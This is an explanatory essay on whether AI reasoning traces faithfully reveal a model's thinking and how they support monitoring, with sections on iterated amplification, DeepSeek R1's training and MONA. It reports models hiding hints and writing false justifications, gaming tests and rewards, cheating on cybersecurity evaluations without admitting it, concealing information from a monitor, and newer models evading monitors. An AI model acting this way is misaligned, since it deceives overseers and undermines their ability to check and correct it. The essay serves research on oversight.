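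Even clear prose can leave a reader unsure which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how important each step is to the outcome and tests how well the text alone reveals this. The important steps were reasonably easy to identify in traces that ended in a wrong answer, but nearly impossible to identify in traces that ended in a right one. An overseer may therefore have trouble deciding which parts of a successful trace to check.

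### Does a trace mention the hint?

Researchers can't compare a trace directly with everything that happened inside the model, so they often test faithfulness by asking a question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to save words. In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote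 false justifications for the wrong answer, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes.

Young repeated the main experiment with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace contained an acknowledgment that the model had relied on the hint.

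| What the hint tells the model | Share of traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

A sixth hint put the target answer first among the options, but it changed too few answers to be useful. Of the other hints, models were least likely to acknowledge the two that applied social pressure. The hint about an earlier conversation is unusual because a model has no memory of such a conversation and can't check the claim.

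R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this experiment, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more generous judge may explain the difference. The choice of judge does affect the result, since Sonnet found acknowledgment in 69.7% of all cases, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found it in 82.6%. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, because each model answered only once with it and once without. The percentages therefore don't reliably measure how honest any particular model is, but in both experiments many traces left out something that had apparently changed the answer.

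The trace is still much more informative than the final reply. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Part of this gap is to be expected, since the prompt asked the model to choose one option, not to explain its choice. But a user who sees only the reply would miss most of the evidence.

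*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are also considerably better than ordinary ones at mentioning such cues. Whether they mention a cue depends on what kind it is. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have criticised the whole method because a hint can shape the steps a model writes without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Suppose a model reads that the answer is C, searches for an argument for C, and bases its answer on the one it finds. The trace shows the argument that led to the answer, but not why the model searched for it. Hugh could do the same after talking to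 the mayor, and his message about the cables would look just as innocent.

### Explanation or working memory

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace should not count as an explanation of what a model did unless other evidence supports it. They call a trace faithful only if its steps are sound, if the answer depends on them, and if it discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. They then collect ways in which traces fall short:

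- **Bias.** When researchers arranged examples so that the correct option always had the same letter, older models such as GPT-3.5 often chose that letter and gave other reasons for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.
- **Silent corrections.** A model calculated that the longest side of a triangle was 16, and later used the correct value, 13, without noting the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different answer.
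- **Shortcuts.** On hard competition problems, models sometimes wrote a nonsensical step and still reached the right answer.

Barez and colleagues also estimate how common the contrary view is. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret a model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (17 of 27). A doctor who reads a plausible chain of thought might not realise that the model relied on an irrelevant feature of a scan.

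One of their examples comes from researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum while others worked on the exact digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school. This explanation clearly doesn't match the computation, but the model can do this sum in a single forward pass, so the explanation came after the work was done.

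The main reply to Barez and colleagues is that a model is less able to add its reasons after reaching an answer when the problem is harder. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, treats the trace as working memory, which the model has to use for any calculation too long for one pass. The model can't add its reasons afterwards for these calculations, because it needs the text to reach an answer.

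This is a more cautious version of Roger's second and third hypotheses. The position paper adds that people can understand the text "by default" because models learn to write from human language, though it says this might change. The argument holds even if the text leaves some things out. For example, a trace could include the calculations for a cyberattack but not the reason for carrying it out.

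The position paper distinguishes a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. Hint experiments mostly test the tendency, because a model can pick option C without writing anything and so can use a hint without mentioning it. Their results suggest that traces don't contain every influence on an answer, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could carry out a long plan without writing it down.

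However, many harmful actions don't need a long plan. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them sometimes cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their traces, and that some wrote almost nothing before they cheated. Looking up an answer online is a short step, so a model doesn't need to think it through in writing. When models did discuss whether something counted as cheating, they still went ahead with it.

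### What a monitor gets from the text

The overseer is usually another language model. A company that generates millions of traces can't have people read them all, so it uses a monitor to flag suspicious ones for review. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence.

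A trace can be monitorable without being strictly faithful. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their traces. A monitor can flag the exploit from that phrase even if the rest of the trace is a poor account of what the model computed. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the link from computation to trace and the link from trace to monitor as separate things to test.

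OpenAI's research on measuring monitorability, by Guan and colleagues (2025), uses a score that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains and adopts:

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or zero, and one that flags half of the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it even if the traces stay the same.

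More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, checked records of its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI hasn't published the number of records or a reason for the difference. The monitor may have accepted the other model's justifications, which would be a mild form of the problem Christiano worried about when he limited what a member of the tree could read. In other experiments, traces helped monitors find problems that they missed from actions alone, so this result doesn't settle whether monitors should read them.

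### The models of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning traces are less likely to contain incriminating information about its actions. They are often shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly empty, according to passages quoted by the news site The Stack. Some recent models are also better at evading monitors.

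Astra depends less on written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long the problem takes a person. GPT-5.6 Sol solved problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved problems that take 30.9 minutes, in what OpenAI describes as a single forward pass.

Ought gave each worker in its trees 15 minutes. On this kind of mathematics, Astra can now do about twice as much work between messages as one of those workers, and nobody can read how it does it. A trace by such a model looks more like the messages in HCH, each of which summarises a substantial amount of private thought. But HCH's safety depends on Hugh being a person whom others have reason to trust, whereas the case for reading traces was that very little reasoning could happen out of sight.

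The result also makes Roger's second hypothesis less reassuring, though it doesn't refute it. A problem that takes a student half an hour may not require half an hour of serial steps, because a model can recall facts that the student has to work out and can try several approaches in parallel. A mathematics problem is also very different from a plan to defeat humanity. But by this measure, the amount of reasoning that fits into one pass grew more than eightfold from one model to the next, so nobody can treat it as fixed.

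Harder reasoning still appears in the text. OpenAI gave its models mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked them to solve the problems secretly during a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its trace and actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This is the strongest recent evidence that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, although it covers only one company's models and a monitor set up to look for irrelevant mathematics.

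Other developers have reported similar changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible and informative. These reports rest mostly on the developers' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat or compare. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI tested models before their release, it also found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

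### Thinking without words

All these models still write something, but a model's reasoning would no longer be translucent if it could do long reasoning in its activations, the numbers inside the network, without having to write intermediate results as text. Researchers call this latent reasoning and have built experimental models that do it.

One way is to use a latent-reasoning model, which can feed the final list of numbers from one pass straight into the next instead of choosing a token. A list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, compared with about 17 for a token, and no part of it needs to correspond to a word. The equivalent in HCH would be Hugh sending the next copy a piece of his brain state instead of a note.

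Another way is to use a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model that runs its 100 layers 20 times has 2,000 layers' worth of serial steps in one pass, which was Roger's limit, without needing 2,000 separately trained layers. Roger had listed deeper or looped designs among the main ways the hypotheses could turn out wrong.

Roger doubted that models that feed numbers back to themselves instead of tokens would win. Choosing one token throws away noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning. It also keeps the model's input similar to the human text it learned from, whereas a model that feeds numbers back to itself has to learn how to use them. But Davies and Bearman point out that removing the token step could make models faster and more capable, so competing companies have a reason to try.

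As of late 2026, no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in place of text in a leading model. Press reports have suggested that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to The Stack, OpenAI is confident that architecture changes did not cause the drop in monitorability. It links the drop to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning first, which does not explain where that ability came from.

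If a company stopped using written reasoning altogether, outsiders with access to the raw traces would notice at once. A looped model would be harder to spot because it would still write traces while doing more of its reasoning between tokens. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders both the traces and details of the architecture.

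## Does training build the kind of reasoner that amplification describes?

An overseer who reads reasoning traces checks a model after it has been trained. Christiano wanted iterated amplification to shape the model during training, by having it imitate only answers that came from steps a person would take. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained R1-Zero almost entirely on whether its final answers were correct.

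### Five puzzles and a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the amplification loop on five kinds of puzzle. In each, the model X gets a set of facts and has to answer questions about them. One puzzle is equivalent to working out who has a parcel after 13 passes, when each of 64 people always passes it to one particular person and no two pass to the same one. The other four involve finding the value of a variable that depends on other variables, the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern, the distance between two points in a network, and the label of the group a point belongs to.

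A hand-written program, H, took the place of the person. Suppose the parcel starts with Ana. H splits the question as follows:

1. It asks X who has Ana's parcel after 6 passes. X answers Ben.
2. It asks X who has a parcel that starts with Ben after 6 passes. X answers Carla.
3. It looks up the person to whom Carla passes parcels. That is Dev, so H answers Dev.

H can look up single facts, such as the last one, and always gets them right. H gets everything else from X. The new training example for X then contains only the question about Ana and the answer "Dev", without Ben or Carla.

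Some of H's subquestions are no easier than the original. To find the first stop on the shortest route through a network, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. The answers get slightly better with each round.

The team also trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H didn't have to produce every training example. Training this model took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each kind of puzzle. Teaching X from correct answers alone took tens of millions of examples, far more than people could write. The team expects realistic tasks to need many more calls than these puzzles did.

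X learned all five puzzles. At worst, it learned somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and it used about twice the computation per question. Errors accumulated a little. If X gets questions about 6 passes right 98% of the time, H gets two correct answers in a row only about 96% of the time.

These results show that the loop can be stable without anyone supplying the correct answers. But a program can split such puzzles perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments also didn't test safety, since bad intentions could play no part in a puzzle about parcels.

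The trained X doesn't reason like a tree either. Christiano and colleagues describe the tree as something training uses and then discards, and they expect X to reach the answers in its own way, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. Amplification therefore doesn't guarantee anything about how the trained model thinks, and its safety has to come from the source of the answers the model learns to give.

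### The argument for safety

The safety argument works like a proof by induction. In the first round X knows nothing, so it learns from what H, here a person with good intentions, can do alone. In the next round H answers harder questions with the help of copies of X. If those copies are trying to help, and H takes only steps that H endorses, the combined answer should serve H's intentions too. If the new X learns faithfully from this team, H can trust it as a helper in the following round. X may become far more capable than H, but no step has introduced an aim that H doesn't have.

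Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders gives an example of a split that looks sensible but is unsafe. H gets the question "What action does the user want me to take?" and divides it into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" The copy that answers the second question works from an approximate list of values, so it may choose an action that scores well on the list but that the user would hate. Even when each question looks harmless, H has to understand what will result from combining the answers.

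A commenter on Saunders's post distinguishes choosing a good training target from getting the model to learn it faithfully. Evolution had a clear target, the spread of genes, but produced humans, who want many other things. The commenter thought amplification was a real advance in choosing a target, but that the whole approach was most likely to fail at getting the model to learn it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra safeguard, in which the person and the copies together periodically inspect the model during training.

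### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's method is called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes 16 separate attempts, and a program checks the final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula that turns the results into a training signal:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is one attempt's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong,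 the rewards provide no basis for preferring one attempt over another.

The whole trace gets a single score, so a false start that the model later abandoned gets the same credit as the idea that solved the problem. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, or 86.7% when graded on the most common of several answers.

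DeepSeek deliberately trained the model without first showing it worked solutions. Its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they hoped it would find better ones that people don't use. Amplification, by contrast, gets its safety from keeping to human ways of reasoning.

R1 itself was trained more conventionally. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and this early version scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning and further training on selected examples raised the score to 79.8% in the finished R1. A reward for keeping to one language made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

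### Step scores and tree search

DeepSeek also tried to reward individual steps, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It reports three difficulties. In general reasoning, it's hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It's also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the scorer takes more computation. The scorer helped rank finished answers, but in large-scale training it didn't help enough to justify the extra computation.

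The second failed attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaGo Zero uses to look ahead. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into parts and explore different continuations of each. Because the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in chess, DeepSeek capped how many the model explored, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needs a second model to estimate how promising an unfinished solution is, and DeepSeek found it difficult to train one well enough for the two models to keep improving each other.

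This tree differs from an HCH tree because its branches are different ways to continue the same solution, whereas the branches in HCH are different subquestions whose answers a reasoner combines. DeepSeek's failure with it is therefore weak evidence about delegation.

DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove either approach unworkable, and tree search has since had some success in training. In *DeepSearch* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on six sets of mathematics problems after 50 additional training steps with tree search, compared with 61.78% after 325 additional steps of ordinary training. But the rewards in this kind of training still come from checking final answers, not from a person judging the reasoning steps.

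### What a correct answer leaves unjudged

The safety argument requires that H endorses each step, and this is the condition that R1-Zero's training drops.

Suppose a model calculates 351 × 5019 and writes 300 × 5019 = 1,505,800, which is 100 too high, and 50 × 5019 = 250,850, which is 100 too low. The errors cancel, so the total is correct and the trace gets the full reward. A trace with correct products but a mistake in the final addition gets no reward for its answer.

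Over many problems, outcome rewards favour sound reasoning, because errors rarely cancel out to give a correct answer. But these rewards favour sound reasoning only as far as it produces correct answers. If a model can get the same reward by using a leaked answer, training encourages that too, as happened when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for following hints. Faithful distillation doesn't help, because it copies bad habits too.

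DeepSeek did evaluate some reasoning traces in R1's later training. For general requests, a safety model trained on 106,000 labelled examples scored both the reasoning and the answer. A separate helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because more steps could lead to reward hacking. The safety score also covers the whole response, so it doesn't show which reasoning steps are sound.

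The two methods were designed for different tasks. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on tasks whose answers nobody can check. They note that with an external measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever works best, and no person would need to propose a way to split the task. That is roughly what R1-Zero did with mathematics. DeepSeek says it had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. R1's success therefore doesn't refute the safety argument, though that argument is no reason to trust R1.

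### Learning from long thought

The two kinds of training still have something in common. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017, Christiano suggests that outside Go, a system could replace AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 steps of search by splitting a question into pieces or by updating a workspace many times to "think longer" about an issue. The second method is close to what a model does when it writes a trace.

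| System | What makes it stronger | What the learner copies | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Search through possible moves | The move that the search picks | Winning under the rules of Go |
| Amplification in 2018 | H with several calls to X | The final answer only | H's way of splitting and combining |
| R1-Zero | A long trace and 16 attempts | Whole traces that succeed | A correct final answer |
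| R1's distilled models | R1's long traces | R1's responses, with their reasoning | Whatever R1 learned to do |

The distilled models are the closest match to amplify-then-distil. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to imitate them, with no reinforcement learning. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek also gave a model of the same size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of training it on R1's samples, and it scored 47.0%. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

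However, these students learn to think at length, while X in 2018 learned to answer directly. The students are faster mainly because they are smaller. DeepSeek also describes only one round of distillation, in which no student became part of the next teacher. Its researchers conclude that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

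R1-Zero's training repeats many times, but its reasoning traces grew longer as it improved, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network gets better at choosing moves without search. A model may still learn things from long traces that improve its quick judgments. GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning would fit this, though OpenAI hasn't explained it.

In making his comparison, Christiano warned that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve an AI's intentions. A commenter explained that a strong enough search exploits any flaw in the goal. Thinking longer might preserve the AI's intentions if the system starts out close enough to wanting the right things. R1-Zero does think longer, but a simple goal determines which kinds of thinking its training reinforces.

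R1-Zero's answer checker also provides the external standard that amplification lacks. In this respect its training is closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification.

### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime critic of Christiano's proposals, has asked what the labs' reliance on outcome rewards means for amplification. Language models seemed to Dai unable to reason well enough, even after training on nearly all human writing, for iterated amplification to raise their abilities without limit. Dai asked whether the weakness lay in language models, in human reasoning (in which case HCH would never have worked) or in reasoning itself.

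According to one reply, language models were partly to blame and their weakness was fixable, but HCH also has a limit. Reasoning can't make up for missing evidence, and looking at the world often takes much less effort than working something out. A tree of a billion people can't predict next month's weather in detail from a few measurements, however well they divide the work. According to the same reply, outcome training partly resembles amplification, since a model takes a long time to work something out and then learns to do it faster.

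A second person agreed, but thought this works only for a model that can already tell which lines of thought are promising. A model can learn this from the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming, but other fields have fewer. A third found the question too abstract without a description of the amplification procedure, and compared HCH's weakness to that of language models. Someone who thinks about a problem for a long time builds up intuitions about it, and these are lost when passed on in messages.

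The point about evidence seems right, but it applies to any system that only thinks, including a model writing a trace, so it can't explain why labs chose outcome rewards over amplification. Dai's question also assumes that labs made this choice because amplification would fail, which DeepSeek's report doesn't support. DeepSeek tried step scores and tree search, but doesn't mention trying having a person and copies of a model answer questions together. A simpler explanation is that a program can check millions of mathematics answers for almost nothing.

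### Judging the process or the outcome

Ought had predicted pressure of this kind. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) arranges AI systems between two extremes. At one end, developers adjust the whole system to improve its final results. At the other, they divide a task into steps that people understand and judge whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers used the second approach to gain confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, since they couldn't launch a hundred telescopes and keep the design that worked.

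One example from Ought is asking whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with unsuitable participants or weak methods, and summarise the rest. People could judge each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improved. A system trained on outcomes would instead need a record of how earlier advice had turned out.

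Ought gives two reasons to prefer judging the process rather than the outcome. For long-term questions, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, the outcomes arrive too late to train on. And a capable enough system will eventually find ways to make its results look better than they are.

But Ought also called outcome training an attractor, a state that systems tend to slide into. Developers can nearly always raise a single measure of success by training all the parts together, and the parts then stop doing their assigned jobs. A process-based system might resist this by rejecting changes that make its parts harder to understand, though Ought thought this state was less stable. In 2022 it thought either approach could still win out, but noted that OpenAI and DeepMind were better equipped for outcome training. R1 was trained on outcomes in mathematics and programming, as Ought had feared.

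Training that scores individual steps is still outcome-based rather than process-based if a program scores each step by how often it leads to a correct answer.

### Approving a plan before anyone sees the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to bring back a judge who looks ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to set up a trick now that pays off later. MONA trains each action only on

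immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each action makes sense.

The team, from Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass.
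- **Loan applications.** A model rewrites an application and then decides on it, while a monitor looks for mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision.
- **Blocks and a camera.** In a small simulated world, a program earns a reward for delivering one block. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice.

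MONA prevented the trick in all three settings. In the first, its model scored lower on the training reward but wrote much better programs, as measured by a separate, stricter test. The tricks returned when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes.

MONA does not stop a model from fooling the overseer with a single action, such as a flattering answer. Using it also means losing good strategies that no overseer would understand. AlphaGo's most famous move, for instance, looked like a mistake to experts at first. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are too small to justify the loss.

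In MONA, a step ends when the model gets a reward or a response from its surroundings, so a reasoning model's whole trace can fit inside one step. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique of a closely related proposal, gives the example of an AI that thinks unobserved for five hours and then suggests sending an email. The overseer would judge only the email. This kind of supervision removes the incentive to seek power through real-world actions that bring later rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's private thinking is free of aims its overseers would reject. The critique therefore objects that people can use the word "process" to present a hope about what happens inside the AI as if it were a plan.

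According to the same critique, the loss of ability is likely to be very large for advanced AI, though perhaps zero for the models of the critique's time. Late in a long project, a good next step may depend on hundreds of things the AI has learned along the way. An overseer who sees only that step is in the same position as a copy of Hugh who sees only one subquestion, and may have to redo much of the project to judge the step.

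## Do many short thinkers do as well as one long one?

A comment on Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which each member thinks only briefly, though their combined thinking time may add up to centuries. HCH is useful only if its members can split hard thinking into such short pieces.

### Choosing a house with an army of clones

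Christiano wanted HCH to produce enlightened judgment, which readers often take to mean what a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. In an online discussion, one sceptic asked where this reading came from and saw no reason to expect a tree of short thinkers to do anything similar.

A defender of the idea replied with an example about buying a house. The buyer is considering hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and cares about dozens of features of each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. With enough time, the buyer would look at every neighbourhood and pick the best. With many clones, the buyer could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the reports on each neighbourhood into one judgment, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods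 each and 20 features to check, the clones would produce 120,000 reports on 6,000 neighbourhoods, and the tournament would take 13 rounds.

The sceptic answered that this assumes problems factor, meaning they divide into parts people can work on separately. HCH's defenders agreed. They said that in a plan for making AI safe, the question that has to factor is "How good is the AI's proposed action?", and nobody knows yet whether it does.

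The example of choosing a house favours the tree, because a clone can look up the crime rate in a neighbourhood without knowing what homes cost there. But one person who views thirty houses also learns what they want. At the twentieth, they may notice that they care about morning light, which nobody had listed as a criterion, and reconsider the first nineteen. A clone could notice this too, but somebody would then have to send all the others out again.

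HCH may not need to match a long-lived thinker. One defender proposed a weaker requirement, that a large team of copies of a non-expert should be as capable as an expert. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner who has never drafted a contract should be able to draft one as well as an owner who is good at drafting them. The sceptic found this more sensible because it doesn't suggest that the tree works like one person with more time. It is also a clearer standard, since nobody knows what a person would be like after thinking for 10,000 years, or whether anyone should trust them.

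Cotra suggested a way to test something close to the weaker claim. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on feedback from top hedge fund analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people. Both groups would get the best available AI assistants and methods for splitting up questions. If the methods work, the two models should behave alike.

These schemes use short working times mainly to save money. It is much easier to collect a billion examples of people thinking for 10 minutes than for 1,000 days. In another discussion, somebody imagined a model that predicts what an average person would answer after thinking for t minutes, for any t the user chose. It isn't obvious why anyone with such a model would need a tree. The reply was that a model trained on 10-minute examples might not generalize to 1,000 days, because people who think for that long may get into states of mind that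 never occur in the first 10 minutes.

A reasoning model is much like this imagined model, with a thinking-token budget in place of t. But developers extended its thinking mostly by rewarding correct answers, not by training it on examples from people who had thought for years. That training doesn't ensure that a long trace reaches the conclusion a person would reach after long reflection.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

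Wei Dai's objection to splitting tasks is that people know things they can't explain, and can use this knowledge only when they see the whole task. One example is the French translator who isn't allowed to read a whole sentence. If every member of the tree sees only a fragment, none of them can use this knowledge, however many members there are.

The most hopeful answer came from a commenter who was fond of explicit reasoning. The commenter argued that people already split up mathematics problems without losing anything, and that when they decide an explicit method is better than their intuition, they are usually right. With a large enough budget, explicit reasoning might therefore beat intuition on many kinds of problem, and it would also be easier to predict. The commenter accepted that HCH has a serious problem if intuition does better and no amount of extra work makes up for it.

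Dai replied that the members of a tree may have to reason explicitly even where they think it works worse. He also wanted somebody to work through a complete example of a task split into very small pieces. He was reluctant to try it himself, because if he got stuck he wouldn't know whether the task was impossible or he had made a bad choice several branches up. The optimistic commenter later became less optimistic, saying that the pieces would have to be tiny and that people might find the structure holding them together almost incomprehensible.

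The objection is strongest against Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer, who may see only a few words at a time. A member with 15 minutes can read a whole page of French and translate it by feel, but can't spend three months developing a feel for a problem. A reasoning model can read the whole task at once and use anything in its weights, including knowledge it can't explain, so it has an advantage over both kinds of tree on this point. It is less clear how much the model can learn from a problem within one trace.

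### Groups of people who want the same thing

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against all proposals that rely on splitting up problems. His evidence was that human organisations often do badly at dividing work that one capable person could do alone. Members of an HCH tree imitate people, so he expected the tree to have the same troubles.

Dai, who is not an enthusiast for HCH, thought the comparison was too hasty. Economists attribute much of the waste in firms and markets to people's differing interests. For example, workers claim credit for others' work, and sellers hide defects. Copies of one person have the same interests, and a tree also has unlimited free labour to coordinate the others. Dai asked why these advantages wouldn't be enough.

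Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and weren't fighting over credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks the bigger difficulty is information, because it is hard to find out whose work helped and how much a request burdens the person who has to carry it out.

Another participant supported this with a story about a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They all trusted each other to report honestly, and the price still saved them most of the arguing. Dai accepted the story, but pointed out that lengthy negotiation may not be much of a problem in a tree with free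 labour.

Wentworth also described how a tree could go wrong even if all its members mean well. Somebody far down might ignore their question and answer that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the person above them passes it up. In a tree with billions of members, many people would send such messages, and the most persuasive ones would be the most likely to survive each level. This resembles the attacks that Christiano worried about, but it doesn't require an attacker. One suggestion was to have 90% or even 99% of the tree check the rest. Wentworth replied that designing those checks is about as hard as making AI safe.

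He accepted that some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets with many interchangeable products, and he was more optimistic about dividing work in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world. He also agreed that a group of 100 can do in a month whatever one person can, if one member does all the work and the others don't interfere. HCH rules this out because no member may do a large share. His main point was that using a tree to solve alignment would mean splitting nearly every subproblem, and one that people can't split could spoil the result.

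This seems to state the burden of proof fairly, but human organisations are weak evidence about an HCH tree, because a tree can run the same question a thousand times and compare the answers. Small experiments can at least show where splitting a question into parts goes wrong.

### A programming relay

From September to November 2018, Ought tested the idea with programmers, who worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematics and a working program. A typical easy problem asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had 10 minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then a new programmer took over. This continued until someone got the right answer, which the website could confirm.

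103 programmers volunteered a total of 48 hours. They started 40 problems and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

This result is limited evidence against relays. The 48 hours average just 72 minutes per problem, only 25 of the problems had more than five players, and many relays stopped early. Ought also didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

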